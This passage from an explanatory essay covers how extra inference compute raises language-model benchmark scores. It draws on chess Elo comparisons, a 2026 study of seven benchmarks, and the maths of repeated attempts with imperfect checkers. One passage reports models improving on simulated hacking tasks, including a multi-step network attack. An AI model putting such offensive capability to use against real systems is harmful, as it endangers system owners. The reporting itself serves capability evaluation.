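Ord has since observed that using 100 times the inference compute often raises a reasoning model's benchmark score from about 20% to 80%, though some models level off sooner. That multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 16 over 6.6 doublings of compute, or 73 Elo points per doubling. The similarity to the old 70-point rule in chess is probably a coincidence, because the slope depends on how widely the questions vary in difficulty, and a benchmark's designers could change it by choosing different questions.

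Whether chess progress looks steady or explosive depends on the scale. *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), part of a series of posts from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, points out that any quantity that grows linearly will grow exponentially after a suitable rescaling. It calls the rescaled rating "ExpElo" but argues that ordinary Elo is the more natural measure of chess skill.

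The previous post in the CITP series used chess ratings to question whether machines that design better machines would cause an "intelligence explosion". Over more than 30 years, computers and chess algorithms had improved exponentially, but Elo ratings had risen only linearly. If machine design is similar, intelligence might grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. After time *T* it would be roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, which is barely faster than linear growth.

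This is the transfer argument used to predict slow progress instead of fast, and it has the same weakness. We can't learn from chess how many Elo points a machine would need to design a chip twice as good. CITP presents the comparison as plausible rather than established, and says it puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

### Measured gains outside games

By 2026 researchers could measure the curves directly outside games. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested language models on seven benchmarks with much larger inference compute budgets than usual. Most of the team works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

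On five of the benchmarks, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, attempted each task ten times. In half the attempts, the researchers told the model after each submission whether its answer was correct, or gave it a score if the task allowed partial credit. In the other half, they told it only that they had saved the answer. The model could submit up to 999 answers, and when its working text grew too long, it summarized the text and continued from the summary. An attempt ended early if the model kept submitting the same answer.

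The table compares the largest budget that evaluators commonly use with the one in the experiment. Budgets are measured in tokens and include all the text a model reads or writes. The last column shows the average gain divided by the number of doublings.

| Benchmark | Task | Usual budget | Tested budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 3.5 |
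| TerminalBench | Work on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions in many fields | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Changes to real software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.03 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that raising budgets beyond the usual level would bring little gain on the two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. This is convincing for SWE-Bench Pro but less so for TerminalBench, where the budget rose by only 37% and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The gain per doubling on TerminalBench was also not far below that on FrontierMath, although the FrontierMath figure is rough, with a margin of 11 points either way, because the test used only 12 problems.

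The other two benchmarks test hacking, with a partly different set of models. One has 71 tasks in which a model must find a hidden piece of text in a computer system, and all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated network, and three of the five models tested were still improving at 100 million tokens. A model counted as still improving if it gained at least one percentage point for every tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low threshold.

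In the network attack, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, levelled off, seemingly because it had reached the limit of its ability. The newest, Claude Mythos Preview, also levelled off, but probably because it had already completed most of the steps. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than their successors, which generally kept improving. This fits gwern's view that a weak model soon runs out of useful places to search. It also means that a test with a small budget can understate the progress between generations of models.

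Extra computation produced steady gains on several tasks outside games and almost none on others. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) allows for this variation even though it predicts steady gains. It models reasoning as a partly random path through a network of learned skills. Under this theory, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the best way to use the compute depends on the difficulty of the task and the ability of the model.

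### Repeated attempts need a way to recognise success

The simplest way to use more computation is to try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If a model solves a hard problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 40% (1 − 0.95^10). But a correct answer is useful only if someone can tell which one it is. The table compares a perfect checker with one that accepts every correct answer and also 2% of the wrong ones. In both cases, the user takes the first answer that passes. The last column shows the results without a checker, when the user picks an answer at random.

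| Attempts | Perfect checker | Checker that accepts 2% of wrong answers | No checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 5% |
| 50 | 92% | 70% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 72% | 5% |

With the imperfect checker, more attempts cannot raise the success rate above about 72%. Each attempt has a 0.05 probability of producing a correct answer that the checker accepts and a 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019 probability of producing a wrong one that it accepts, so 0.05/0.069 of accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem that the model solves only 0.5% of the time, the limit falls to 20%. Harder problems therefore need stricter checkers as well as more attempts.

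Taking the model's most common answer can work without a checker if its wrong answers vary and its correct ones agree. On a problem it solves 5% of the time, a single common mistake would usually outnumber the correct answers.

The formula also applies to one task at a time, and using an average success rate for *p* can be badly misleading. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones with the same total budget, and counted the ten as a success if any succeeded. For HealthBench, success meant a score above the median.

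| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

If each short attempt at Humanity's Last Exam had a 20% chance of solving any given question, ten attempts would solve 89% of the questions. The measured figure of 61% suggests that the models had almost no chance on many questions, and that more attempts of the same kind would not help with those.

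These results support Yudkowsky's preference for speed over numbers only on some tasks. On FrontierMath, one long attempt was better than ten short ones until the total budget reached 9 or 10 million tokens. For three of the newer models, the long attempt was still better at the token limit. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten short attempts were better once the budget reached about 219,000 tokens.

### Automatic checkers and human judges

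The two benchmarks that gained most from ten short attempts are also the two graded by another language model, which had a reference answer or a list of criteria written by doctors. Someone with a new medical question has neither, so the higher scores show that the attempts included good answers, but not that a user could find them. McFadyen and colleagues checked that unreliable grading did not cause the difference.

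The same problem affects their main results. They counted an attempt as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model could not identify which one. When they counted only the first or the last submission, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Success rates did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct solution kept it. A small pilot test suggests that a language model can recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the answers.

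Telling models whether they were right made the largest difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Resubmitting raised the success rate by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and by 9.3 without it. On SWE-Bench Pro the gains were 16.0 and 12.7 points. On the other three benchmarks, feedback had no statistically significant effect.

Formal proof is the closest equivalent to a game with clear rules. A proof checker can verify every step without knowing the solution in advance, and it almost never accepts an invalid proof. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what they intended. Tests for code are less strict, since a program can pass every test and still fail in a case the tests do not cover. As in the example with the 2% error rate, more attempts also produce more wrong programs that pass.

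When people have to judge the results, checking them can cost more than producing them. Suppose a model writes 50 draft reports for $1 each, and an expert who charges $100 an hour needs half an hour to assess each one. The drafts cost $50 and the assessments $2,500, so cutting the model's price by 90% would reduce the total by less than 2%. In chess, by contrast, an engine can play a million games and score each one at no extra cost.

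When outputs are easy to check, developers can also keep the gains from search. Ord describes how a developer could follow the AlphaGo Zero loop by having a model produce many proofs or programs, selecting the correct ones and training the next model on them. For essays, he suggests several rounds of editing and selecting for originality and lack of errors. But a model trained on the selected essays will also learn the judge's mistakes.

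### Tasks without an undo button

Search also depends on being able to try an action without lasting consequences. A programming agent can often do this by running its code, observing the failure and restoring the files. A doctor cannot give a patient one treatment, see how it turns out and then go back to try another. A language model can predict the consequences instead, but its errors accumulate. If it predicts each step correctly 95% of the time, it gets a ten-step plan right only 60% of the time. The chess transformer MAV updated even strange positions correctly in 99.6% of cases, which would give 96% over ten steps.

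Ellis-Mohr and colleagues note that the search space is also far more constrained in games than in open-ended text. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, while a language model might choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000. Looking one token further ahead in every possible continuation would take 100,000 times the computation, or nearly 17 doublings. Models avoid this by considering only a few likely continuations, so they depend on learned knowledge to select them.

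The benchmark results fit this account only loosely. Models could run code on FrontierMath, TerminalBench, SWE-Bench Pro and the hacking tasks, and scores on most of these kept rising. But scores rose little on SWE-Bench Pro, and they rose a good deal on Humanity's Last Exam, where the models had no tools. The benchmarks also differ in subject, grading and usual budget, so comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from the ability to try things out. A cleaner experiment would give a model the same tasks at several budgets, with and without the ability to run its code.
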